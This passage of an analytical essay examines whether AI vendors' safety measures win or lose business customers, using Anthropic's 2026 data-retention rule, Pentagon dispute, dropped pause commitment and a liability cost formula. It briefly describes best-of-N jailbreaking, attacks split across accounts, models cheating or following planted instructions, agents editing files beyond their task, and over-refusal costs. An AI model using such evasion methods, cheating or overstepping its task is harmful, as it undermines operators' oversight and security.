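Companies also buy from several vendors to protect themselves. Among the businesses in Ramp's data that pay OpenAI or Anthropic, more than half pay both. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the large companies they surveyed were using or testing three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises Anthropic's customers to resist long contracts and consider using several models. Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet in this market.

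This habit, known as hedging, would have helped Anthropic even if buyers had thought its models no better than OpenAI's. Suppose 80 out of 100 companies pay only OpenAI, 10 pay only Anthropic and 10 pay neither. If half of each vendor's customers also start paying the other vendor as insurance, Anthropic's adoption rate rises fivefold, from 10% to 50%, and OpenAI's rises from 80% to 85%, even though no company has come to prefer Claude.

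Hedging cannot explain all of Anthropic's growth, because hedging alone would only have narrowed the gap with OpenAI, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI. It also cannot explain why companies buying AI for the first time gave Anthropic most of their money by March 2026, since they had no existing vendor to hedge against.

Companies that use cheap open-weight models often divide their work between those models and ones from Anthropic or OpenAI. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI in June 2026 used platforms that serve open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January. Of these businesses, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 85.8% also paid OpenAI. They spent a median of $248 per employee that month, about 23 times as much as the typical business that pays for AI.

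In Gray Swan's tests, open-weight models were far worse than Claude at resisting planted instructions, so some of Anthropic's most enthusiastic customers are probably also buying models that are much easier to hijack. They may not care, or they may send sensitive work to Claude and use open models for tasks like sorting product reviews, where a hijacked model could do little damage. The platforms also offer some closed models, so Ramp's figures cannot show how many companies fit either explanation.

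Open models have taken little money from the leading vendors so far, and they matter more because they limit prices. In a May ranking of software vendors (Ramp, 2026), four of the ten fastest-rising companies sold access to a wider range of cheaper models.

### Reliability as part of capability

So far the evidence favours coding ability over caution as the explanation for the growth. A defender of premise 3 can reply that this comparison wrongly separates the two, because companies buy coding agents partly for their reliability. Unlike a chatbot that only suggests a line of code, an agent that works on a company's software for hours has to follow instructions and stay within its task, or somebody has to supervise it.

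Suppose a task would take a developer eight hours. Agent A completes 90% of such tasks, but it sometimes changes files it shouldn't, so the developer spends three hours checking each task. Agent B completes only 80%, but it follows its instructions and needs one hour of checking. If the developer has to redo every failed task from scratch, A takes an average of 3.8 hours of the developer's time per task, and B takes 2.6. The company should buy B, even though A would score higher on a coding test.

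Menlo Ventures' account of Opus 4.5 supports this reply. It attributes the model's importance to its ability to work with limited oversight, which requires both skill and steadiness. The large companies surveyed by Wang and colleagues also connected the two. More than half said reasoning models had sped up their use of AI. One benefit they cited was greater trust, which they attributed to the models' accuracy and ability to explain their answers.

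The reply also explains why a reputation dating from 2021 might start to matter only in 2025. When models mostly answered questions, a person read each answer and could ignore a bad one. Once agents could edit files and run programs, restraint mattered more, even if Claude was no more restrained than before.

But businesses may have bought coding agents first, and spent so much on them, because they need less trust in coding than elsewhere. Menlo Ventures says that spending concentrates where people can verify an agent's results. Software usually comes with automatic tests that can catch faulty code before it reaches customers, and developers can restore an earlier version if an agent spoils the current one. A legal department has no equivalent test for a bad contract. Tests don't catch everything, though. If an agent deletes another team's data while fixing a bug, the repaired program may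 still pass every test.

The reply also applies to only part of what people mean by caution. It gives businesses a reason to pay for agents that obey instructions and respect limits, but not for agents that refuse requests. It may even be a reason against asking permission. If an agent stops every ten minutes to check whether it may continue, a developer can't leave it to work alone, and the company loses much of what it paid for. The most valuable agent would ask before deleting a database but not before renaming a variable.

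The claim that safety sells also becomes impossible to test if every improvement in Claude counts as an improvement in reliability, because any sale of a better model would then be evidence for it. To avoid this, researchers need to measure how often an agent completes its tasks separately from how often it does something it shouldn't, and then see which one customers respond to.

### Data that could separate the explanations

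The records of companies that use several vendors would help most. Many of these companies automatically send each task to whichever model suits it, and their logs could show the price, success rate and number of unauthorised actions for each model and type of task. If a company kept sending work to the more restrained of two agents when the other was equally successful and cheaper, it would be paying for restraint. If it did so only for tasks with access to customers' data, the logs would also show where the company considered restraint worth the higher price.

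Comparing sales before and after a new release would be less useful, because vendors usually improve several things at once. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests, but according to Rijo, Anthropic also told investors that the new model cut the cost of a task by about 40%. Strong sales of Opus 5.5 wouldn't show whether customers liked its restraint or its price.

New information about an existing model gives a cleaner test, since the model's ability and price stay the same. Businesses got such information in December 2026, when Gray Swan's tracker published models' cheating rates. Ramp could use its weekly figures on token spending to check whether Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then lost business to models of similar ability and price. If they did, that would suggest that buyers care about restraint but hadn't known how often these models cheated. If spending didn't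 change, buyers might be indifferent or might not have read the results.

Ramp could also publish its new spending figures broken down by both department and vendor. If Anthropic's share were as high in legal, finance and customer service teams as in engineering, coding ability would no longer be enough to explain its growth.

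## When a vendor's safety rules cost it business customers

Premise 4 is that business buyers reward the same caution that early writers expected to be costly. A coding agent that keeps to its instructions is a poor test of this, because its restraint protects the company that pays for it. Many of the precautions the early writers meant protect other people, such as strangers whom a hacker might attack with a model's help, so the customer is inconvenienced for little benefit. Cases where a safety rule got in a customer's way are therefore a better test, and Anthropic had several in 2026.

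### Why Anthropic began storing prompts

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, but Anthropic added safeguards to Fable, mainly against hacking and the misuse of biology. The release also brought a new rule, set out in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, that Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers these models.

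The rule affected organisations with zero data retention agreements, but not consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned clients that the rule overrode agreements they had already negotiated. Those agreements still covered older Claude models, but a company had to give up zero retention to use the new ones.

Anthropic wanted the data because some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Checking each request as it arrives and then deleting it stops an attacker who asks once for something plainly harmful, but it works badly against one who rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until a version gets through, a method called best-of-N jailbreaking. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The version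 that works may look innocent, and a vendor that has deleted the earlier attempts can't tell that it came at the end of a long series.

An attacker can also split a job across several accounts, using one to ask which programs usually run on a hospital's servers, another to ask which flaws those programs have, and a third to request a script that tests for one of the flaws. A network administrator might make any of these requests, so only someone who saw them together would suspect an attack. Thieves who use a company's stolen login details are also hard to spot, because their requests appear to come from the company's staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that such thefts have happened, and that detecting them requires comparing traffic over time.

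### Who objected

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI models, refused to run its verified tests on Fable because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep flagged content for up to two years, and reviewers it approved could read that content through a logged process. Regulated industries had the most trouble with this policy. A bank that lets another company store its data has to notify its customers, change its contracts and audit how that company handles the data. Rules may also limit who can read privileged legal papers or drug safety reports.

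Anthropic's promise never to train on this data without permission did not solve the problem. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never held their data.

"Security and safety" commonly means both preventing misuse of a model and protecting customers' data, and in this dispute the two goals conflicted. Storing prompts made Claude harder to misuse, but it also created a copy of customers' data that somebody could steal or a court could demand. Many of the customers who cared most about security chose to protect their data.

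Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike its data retention rule, and that it might lose business unless its rivals adopted one too. Early writers had predicted nearly the same thing. Also in August, OpenAI promised zero retention on its most capable models to approved businesses that build them into their own software.

Mowshowitz notes that the S-1 also discusses Fable's retention problems, and he includes them among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter. The size of the loss is hard to estimate. A month after launch, Fable accounted for 11.4% of businesses' spending with Anthropic in Ramp's data. If the rule halved Fable's sales, businesses would otherwise have spent another $11.40 on Fable for every $100 they spent with Anthropic. Anthropic would have lost about $6 of that if those customers bought the same number of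 tokens from cheaper Claude models, which cost about half as much on average, and all of it if they went to OpenAI.

Nobody knows whether the rule halved Fable's sales. Fable was expensive, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it three days after its release, so sales would have been low in the first month anyway. But Ramp's data probably leaves out many large banks and hospitals, which objected most strongly to the rule.

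### Moving the data to the customer's servers

On September 1, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer keeps 30 days of prompts and answers in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen logins. It sends warnings to the customer's security staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

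Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now also has to employ people to deal with the warnings.

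One customer said the safeguards would let it start using AI in sensitive parts of its business. Others wanted help monitoring their own agents, and a bank has good reason to want to know when someone steals its logins. Anthropic had turned a precaution that mostly protected outsiders into something closer to a security service for the buyer. This is some of the best evidence for premise 4, because it suggests that a vendor can sometimes redesign a costly precaution so that customers want it. However, the customers' statements come from Anthropic's own announcement, and most of those customers could not yet use the product they praised.

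The compromise may also protect outsiders less well than the original rule. If the attacker is an employee of the customer, the warning goes to that person's colleagues, who may prefer to keep the matter quiet. An attacker who used logins stolen from several companies might be harder to trace when each company's records are stored separately. Anthropic has explained little about how the system handles such cases.

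Customers did not get everything they wanted either. Popular AI (2026) argues in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that controlling a mandatory copy of the data is different from having no copy. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that neither vendor has published an independent audit of its design or said whether someone suing the vendor could obtain logs that a customer holds.

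Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure from enterprises. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that customers could keep the data on their own servers by November 23. For up to twelve weeks, Anthropic sold its most capable public models to some customers without storing the data it considered necessary for effective detection. The risk may have been small if these customers were mostly banks and hospitals with no wish to attack anyone, though attackers could still have used logins stolen from them.

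OpenAI had meanwhile previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing. It would scan data on the customer's servers, or encrypted data on OpenAI's, and OpenAI would learn only the type of activity found. If both vendors monitor customers similarly, neither will lose many to the other over monitoring. Anthropic therefore lost some of the business its retention rule drove away because it acted before OpenAI did.

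### Legitimate work that looks like misuse

Fable's other safeguards can obstruct legitimate customers. A security company that tests a client's defences has to do much of what an attacker would do, and a vaccine laboratory may need to ask how a virus evades the immune system. When the safeguards flag a request as suspicious, Anthropic's previous best model answers it instead, according to Masnick (2026).

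A weaker answer from the older model is usually more useful than a refusal, but switching models makes Fable less consistent. If the laboratory sends 1,000 questions and the older model answers 40 of them, the laboratory's staff have to find those 40 before they can compare the results. So a precaution can reduce the predictability that Anthropic's defenders say businesses pay for.

Forrester objects mainly to who controls the safeguards. Anthropic alone decides how strict they are, and therefore how much risk is acceptable for its customers' research and security teams, without any real public oversight. Customers can add their own restrictions but cannot adjust Anthropic's.

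Anthropic has responded by giving vetted organisations more access. It first offered its Mythos models to a limited group that could use them to find and fix security flaws. FIS, whose systems banks use to move money, tests Anthropic's most advanced models on its own software through one such scheme, Project Glasswing.

Vetting helps because the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Suppose a vendor receives 1,000 requests for working attack code, 950 from security staff and 50 from criminals. If it refuses them all, it makes 950 false refusals, and if it grants them all, it helps 50 criminals. If it vets 800 of the security staff in advance, it can grant their requests and refuse the rest, which reduces false refusals to 150 without helping any criminals.

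The remaining 150 would probably work mostly for small companies that lack the time or reputation to get through vetting. A trusted-access scheme can therefore reduce the business a vendor loses from large customers because of its safety rules, but a startup in security or biology may still have good reason to buy elsewhere.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic also refuses some uses no matter how trustworthy the customer is. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model that the US military could use in classified settings. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the Defense Department insisted on the right to use it in any lawful way. Fortune (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract or label the company a supply-chain risk.

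On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the "supply chain risk" label the same day. The Pentagon made it official in early March, as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. The label bars military contractors from using Claude in their military work. The armed forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran, according to Fortune (2026).

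The courts have disagreed about the label. A judge temporarily blocked it within weeks, and on August 27 a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026) reported signs of improving relations between the company and the government a week later. But in September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label. By late October, Nolan reports, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

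The contract was small for Anthropic. Even if the military had spent the entire $200 million in the first half of 2026, that would have been only about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in that period. Semafor's *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) repeats a higher estimate by the writer Scott Alexander, who put defence contracts at perhaps 5% of Anthropic's business, or about $800 million over the half-year.

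Losing contractors could matter more to Anthropic than losing the Pentagon. An aircraft maker may still use Claude to help design airliners, but not fighter jets, and it might find it simpler to buy another model for both. In its S-1, Anthropic warned investors of delayed purchases and, however the litigation ends, "significant reputational harm."

### Whether the dispute attracted businesses

Anthropic's business adoption rose faster in March than in any other month on record. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, pointed this out in June, during a second dispute between Anthropic and the government. Kharazian predicted that the new dispute would also help Anthropic, telling TechCrunch that there is "a lot of aura" in having a model "named too dangerous to use" (*Anthropic’s latest feud with the Trump admin may actually help it*, 2026).

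Ramp's monthly figures allow a rough test of this explanation.

| Period | Change in share of businesses paying Anthropic | Events |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | About +1.7 points a month | Anthropic releases Opus 4.5 and Claude Cowork |
| February 2026 | +4.9 points | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6; Trump's order follows on the 27th |
| March | +6.3 points | The Pentagon makes the label official |
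| April | +3.8 points | Users complain of outages and usage limits |
| May | +2.5 points (revised method) | Anthropic releases Opus 4.8 |
| June | About +1.4 points (revised method) | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and has to withdraw it |

Growth had already accelerated before the dispute became a crisis. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* called February's gain the largest Ramp had recorded, and Trump's order came on the month's second-to-last day. New products better explain February's gain, especially since businesses had been slow to respond to Opus 4.5. The dispute accounted for 1.4 points of March's 6.3-point gain if March would otherwise have matched February, but it may have added nothing if growth was going to accelerate anyway.

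Kharazian's remark also fits June better than March. In March the Pentagon wanted to use Claude more freely than Anthropic would allow, and nobody in the government was objecting that the model was too powerful to use. Businesses that admired Anthropic's refusal were rewarding the vendor's conduct, while others may have first heard of Claude through news coverage of the dispute.

Some businesses may have been reacting to OpenAI, which signed its own agreement with the Pentagon and faced a backlash from consumers. OpenAI's adoption rate fell by 2.9 points in April, roughly when companies that objected might have let their subscriptions lapse. But it had also fallen by 1.5 points in February, which was almost over when OpenAI signed the agreement, so adoption was already falling for other reasons.

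The dispute in June was a second test of the effect. On June 12, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models. This time the government did treat the models as dangerous. Yet judging by Ramp's later figures, Anthropic gained only about 1.4 points in June, down from 2.5 in May. The test is imperfect because Anthropic also lost its best public model, which could have hidden any benefit from the publicity.

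Even if the June order did attract some buyers, they may have been rewarding capability rather than caution. *政府“禁令”反成“背书”？*, a Chinese business report by 董, suggests that the order served as an endorsement because it confirmed how capable the Mythos models were. A company that wants the best tool for finding flaws in its software might well be impressed that the government considers a model a weapon.

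The order also shows how weak safeguards can cost a vendor sales. Masnick attributes it to a jailbreak that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reported to the government. TechCrunch called the exact cause unclear but repeated talk that hackers had easily got past Fable's safeguards. If a jailbreak was the reason, stronger safeguards would have kept Fable on sale by preventing the government ban, whether or not customers valued them.

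Kharazian's more modest conclusion has better support. In Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, he wrote that businesses had "shrugged it off" when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk. The label clearly did not frighten most of Ramp's customers. But those customers are disproportionately young technology companies and probably include few large defence contractors, which had the most to fear from the label.

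Wider adoption may also fail to make up for a lost contract. A business with 20 employees that spent Ramp's median of $16.32 per employee per month entirely on Claude would pay Anthropic about $3,900 a year. Anthropic would need about 51,000 such customers to bring in $200 million. It could therefore gain many small customers from a dispute and still lose revenue, although a few heavy users of Claude Code could offset the loss of a large contract.

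### The commitment to pause

On February 24, three days before Trump's order, Anthropic dropped a different safety commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out the precautions Anthropic takes as its models become more powerful, and earlier versions had committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases.

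Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, blamed competition for the change. There is a safety argument for it as well as a commercial one. If the most careful company pauses while the others continue, less careful companies will build the most advanced models, and the careful one will have less influence over the rules for all of them. A pause would help only if it slowed the whole industry or persuaded others to follow.

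Mowshowitz finds the same position in the S-1. As he reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow frontier model development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes the change as the latest in a series. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical limits in the policy with vaguer ones. SaferAI, which grades AI developers' risk management, responded by cutting Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, which moved it from "moderate" to "weak". A year later, SaferAI cut the score to 1.7. The essay notes that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it loosened the policy, and that it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in the month it dropped the pause.

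This pattern is suggestive, but it can't show that investors caused the changes. Anthropic's valuation rose almost continuously over those years, so nearly every decision would have come at a higher valuation than the one before. The critics' stronger point is that a company that has raised $30 billion to build more powerful models has far more to lose by pausing than it did when it made the promise.

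In the same week, Anthropic held to its limits on military use in the Pentagon dispute and abandoned its commitment to pause. The first decision put a few per cent of its revenue at risk. A pause could have put most of it at risk, because customers can leave with little notice and a rival with a better model would have been ready to serve them. Anthropic may accept losing revenue for safety when the loss is small, but not when it threatens the company's position. Or it may have thought that a refusal would achieve something on its own, by keeping Claude out of the surveillance, and that a pause would not.

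Business customers showed no sign of minding. Anthropic's record month for adoption began five days after it dropped the commitment. If many businesses had chosen Claude because its maker was willing to accept losses for safety, some of them should have reconsidered. The news about the Pentagon may have drawn attention away from the policy change, and most buyers had probably never read the policy, but a commitment they didn't know about couldn't have won their business.

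### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic describes the relationship between safety and revenue differently to different audiences. Daniela Amodei told an audience at Stanford that being safe is good for business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), written for investors, is more guarded. It explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The need for this balance suggests that safety does not always make money.

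The risk factors in the S-1 include several ways safety could reduce revenue. Besides the effects of the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic wrote that its positions on AI safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company also listed worse treatment in government contracts and the possible return of export controls. Anthropic still expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

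These warnings don't prove that safety loses vendors money on balance. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have reason to mention even unlikely ones. Executives giving interviews have reason to play risks down. Both accounts could be accurate, since a reputation for safety might attract a bank and offend a government.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated its commitment in the filing, "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to look more like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic expected investors to see safety as an expense. A company confident that its precautions brought in customers would have had good reason to advertise how much it spent on them.

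According to the S-1, the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders will therefore find it hard to overturn a safety rule that loses money, so a rule's survival is not evidence that it is profitable. Customers have more power because they can take their spending elsewhere, and they persuaded Anthropic to change the retention rule within twelve weeks of it taking effect.

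## Why liability raises the value of caution in regulated industries

Banks and hospitals objected to Anthropic's retention rule more strongly than most customers because they are responsible for other people's money, health and data. That responsibility also gives them a reason to want a model that makes fewer harmful errors, even if it refuses more requests. Five quantities determine whether that reason is strong enough to decide a purchase.

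### When caution is worth the extra refusals

A company might have to choose between two equally priced models, a cautious one (A) and a permissive one (B), for work in which every request is legitimate.

- r is a model's false-refusal rate, the share of these requests that it refuses.
- q is its rate of harmful errors, the share of requests on which it does something that costs the company money.
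- u is the value of a finished task.
- c is the cost of handling a refusal, such as a clerk's time.
- L is the company's average loss from a harmful error.

When the model finishes a task, the company gains u. When the model refuses, the company misses out on u and also spends c, so a refusal leaves it u + c worse off than a finished task would. Each harmful error costs a further L. The average value of a request is therefore

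u − r(u + c) − qL

The models differ only in r and q, so A is the better choice when

(qB − qA)L > (rA − rB)(u + c)

The left side is what the company saves because A makes fewer harmful errors, and the right side is what it loses because A refuses more. Dividing the right side by the gap in error rates gives the break-even loss per error. A company should buy A if it loses more than this per error, and B if it loses less.

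The cases below are illustrative, and their figures are invented. In each, B makes one more harmful error than A per 10,000 requests, so the break-even loss equals the cost of A's extra refusals over 10,000 requests.

| Buyer | Extra refusals by A per 10,000 requests | Cost of each (u + c) | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with a customer support bot | 150 (1.5 points) | $1 + $0.50 | $225 |
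| Private user | 150 (1.5 points) | $1 + $0.50 | $225 |
| Security-testing firm | 2,500 (25 points) | $50 + $10 | $150,000 |

A bank that misquotes a fee could easily spend more than $225 correcting the mistake, so it should probably choose A. The private user loses just as much from each refusal, but an error usually wastes only a few minutes, worth perhaps $1. A therefore saves this user a hundredth of a cent per request in errors but costs 2.25 cents in refusals, so B is clearly better. The security firm has far more to lose from an error than the private user does, but it should probably choose B too, because its ordinary work looks like an attack and A refuses a quarter more of it. Heavy liability therefore makes a company prefer the cautious model only if the model is cautious about something other than the company's main business.

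The formula also separates caution from predictability. If A makes fewer harmful errors without refusing more, the right side is zero and everyone should prefer A, including the private user. If A refuses more but makes just as many harmful errors, the left side is zero. The extra refusals prevent no losses, so even a regulated company should prefer B, no matter how heavy its liability.

If L is $1,000, A saves the bank 10 cents per request in errors and costs it 2.25 cents in refusals, so the bank should be willing to pay up to 7.75 cents more per request for A. That is much more than the model itself typically costs. A support conversation of 5,000 tokens costs about a third of a cent at $0.68 per million tokens, the average price Ramp found businesses paying in September.

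Buyers rarely pay such premiums, and one reason may be that they can't tell which model has the lower error rate. If A makes one harmful error in 10,000 requests and B makes two, a bank would have to send each model about 235,000 test requests, and check every answer, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference in refusals is much easier to detect. If A refuses 3.5% of harmless requests and B refuses 2%, about 1,900 requests to each would be enough. A company trying out both models for a few weeks would therefore notice that A refuses more often, but might never learn that it makes fewer harmful errors.

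### How courts and regulators raise the loss

The best-known case of a company paying for its chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. But Air Canada did not accept applications after travel, as stated on another page of its website.

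Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. The chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. A company may therefore be liable for a chatbot's wrong answer even if the answer links to the right information.

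The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, or about US$600, including interest and fees. That is more than twice the bank's break-even loss, but most customers who receive a wrong answer never bring a claim. If one in ten did and won as much, the average payout per error would be about US$60. The airline's full loss was higher, because its staff spent months corresponding with Moffatt and defending the claim, and the case brought it embarrassing publicity. The decision has limited legal weight because it does not bind other courts and Air Canada defended itself poorly, citing contract terms without providing a copy of them.

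A model trained to refuse dangerous requests could have made the same mistake, since nothing about a refund is dangerous.

American bank regulators have been less direct. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risk of acting on faulty models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new guidance does not cover generative AI or agents, and that supervisors won't criticize banks for departing from it. However, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative models and agents still fall under the general rules on risk management and governance.

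In November, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for these tools, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. OCC (2026) suggests banks could tighten their controls as the consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This resembles the formula, in which the same model can be safe enough for one job and too risky for another because L differs.

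The November framework is not enforceable either, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes. But examiners can still make a bank explain itself. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own list of questions to ask and documents to request. A bank whose agent makes a serious error may therefore have to compensate its customers and then spend months satisfying its examiners.

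Bank supervision probably rewards predictability more than refusals. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may reassess each use of AI after a material change, and a vendor's update could be such a change. A bank that uses one model for 40 tasks may have to repeat 40 assessments if an update alters the model's behaviour.

Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital whose agent sends a patient's records to a stranger may have to investigate, notify the patient and pay a fine. Hospitals therefore have a reason to want agents that stay within their permissions. HIPAA does not penalise bad medical advice, for which patients have to bring malpractice claims, so it gives hospitals no reason to prefer a model that refuses to discuss symptoms.

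Lawyers are personally responsible for what they file. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them. The publicity surely hurt them more than the fine. Lawyers have to verify their citations whichever model they use, so a more reliable model mainly saves them time, though it also protects those who don't check.

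The European Union's AI Act will raise L for some companies once its rules for high-risk systems apply. The act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and a lender that breaks the rules for them could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies. A law postponing them took effect six days earlier, on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems like credit checks and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A European bank choosing a model in 2025 may have prepared for the original date, so the rules could have influenced purchases before they applied.

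### What happens when insurers exclude AI

Insurance normally lowers L because the insurer bears part of the loss. If a company's policy covers everything above $10,000, a $1 million claim costs the company $10,000 and probably a higher premium the next year. If the policy excludes AI, the company pays the full $1 million. Even if only one harmful error in 1,000 led to such a claim, the exclusion would add $990 to the average loss per error, more than four times the bank's break-even figure.

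American insurers now have standard wording for excluding generative AI risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy forms that many insurers use, released three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as libel that arise from generative AI. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Chubb, AIG, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed to use these forms or their own equivalents by April. By mid-2026 a review of state filings found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force across 49 states. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that regulators approved over 80% of the forms.

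A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have one in their policies. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that this number might not be known until companies renewed their cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told the magazine that she expected insurers to adopt exclusions rapidly, although some might prefer to cover AI for an extra premium. Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it by default.

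The ISO exclusions matter less to a bank or law firm than Berkley's "absolute" exclusion does. They apply to general liability policies, which mostly cover injury and damage and would probably not have paid for a loss like Air Canada's even without the exclusions. Berkley's exclusion applies to errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. It excludes claims over content that a company produced with AI, or over its failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

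These exclusions give buyers a reason to avoid errors, but insurers don't reward them for choosing a careful model. The exclusions apply to generative AI in general, so a company loses its cover whether it uses the best or worst model in Gray Swan's tests. Some insurers may also be judging the technology by old results. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that exclusions for architects and engineers cite Stanford research in which AI invented information between 20% and 88% of the time. Those rates appear to come from tests of much older models on legal questions.

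Specialist insurance could reward caution more directly. The same paper lists several new AI liability policies, including a $50 million policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that depends on an audit. If companies with cautious models passed such audits more easily or paid lower premiums, they would see the value of caution in their insurance costs instead of estimating it. No insurer appears to publish prices by model yet.

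The losses that have reached court so far do not suggest a high L for most businesses. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) describes a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But the total passed only 700 over six years. The report's growth rates imply roughly 350 new cases in 2025, which is very few for all the American businesses that use AI. Many of the lawsuits concern patents or copyright, and a company can't avoid those by choosing a model that refuses more. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that a vendor, Anthropic, agreed to pay $1.5 billion in the largest copyright settlement in history.

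Gallagher Re concluded that companies deploying other people's AI bear most of the risk. However, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which such companies rarely appear. Both findings could be right, because contracts and insurance gaps can leave a deployer responsible for losses that have not happened yet. Gallagher Re prepared its report with Testudo, which sells AI liability insurance and so benefits when companies worry about being uninsured.

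### What regulated industries buy

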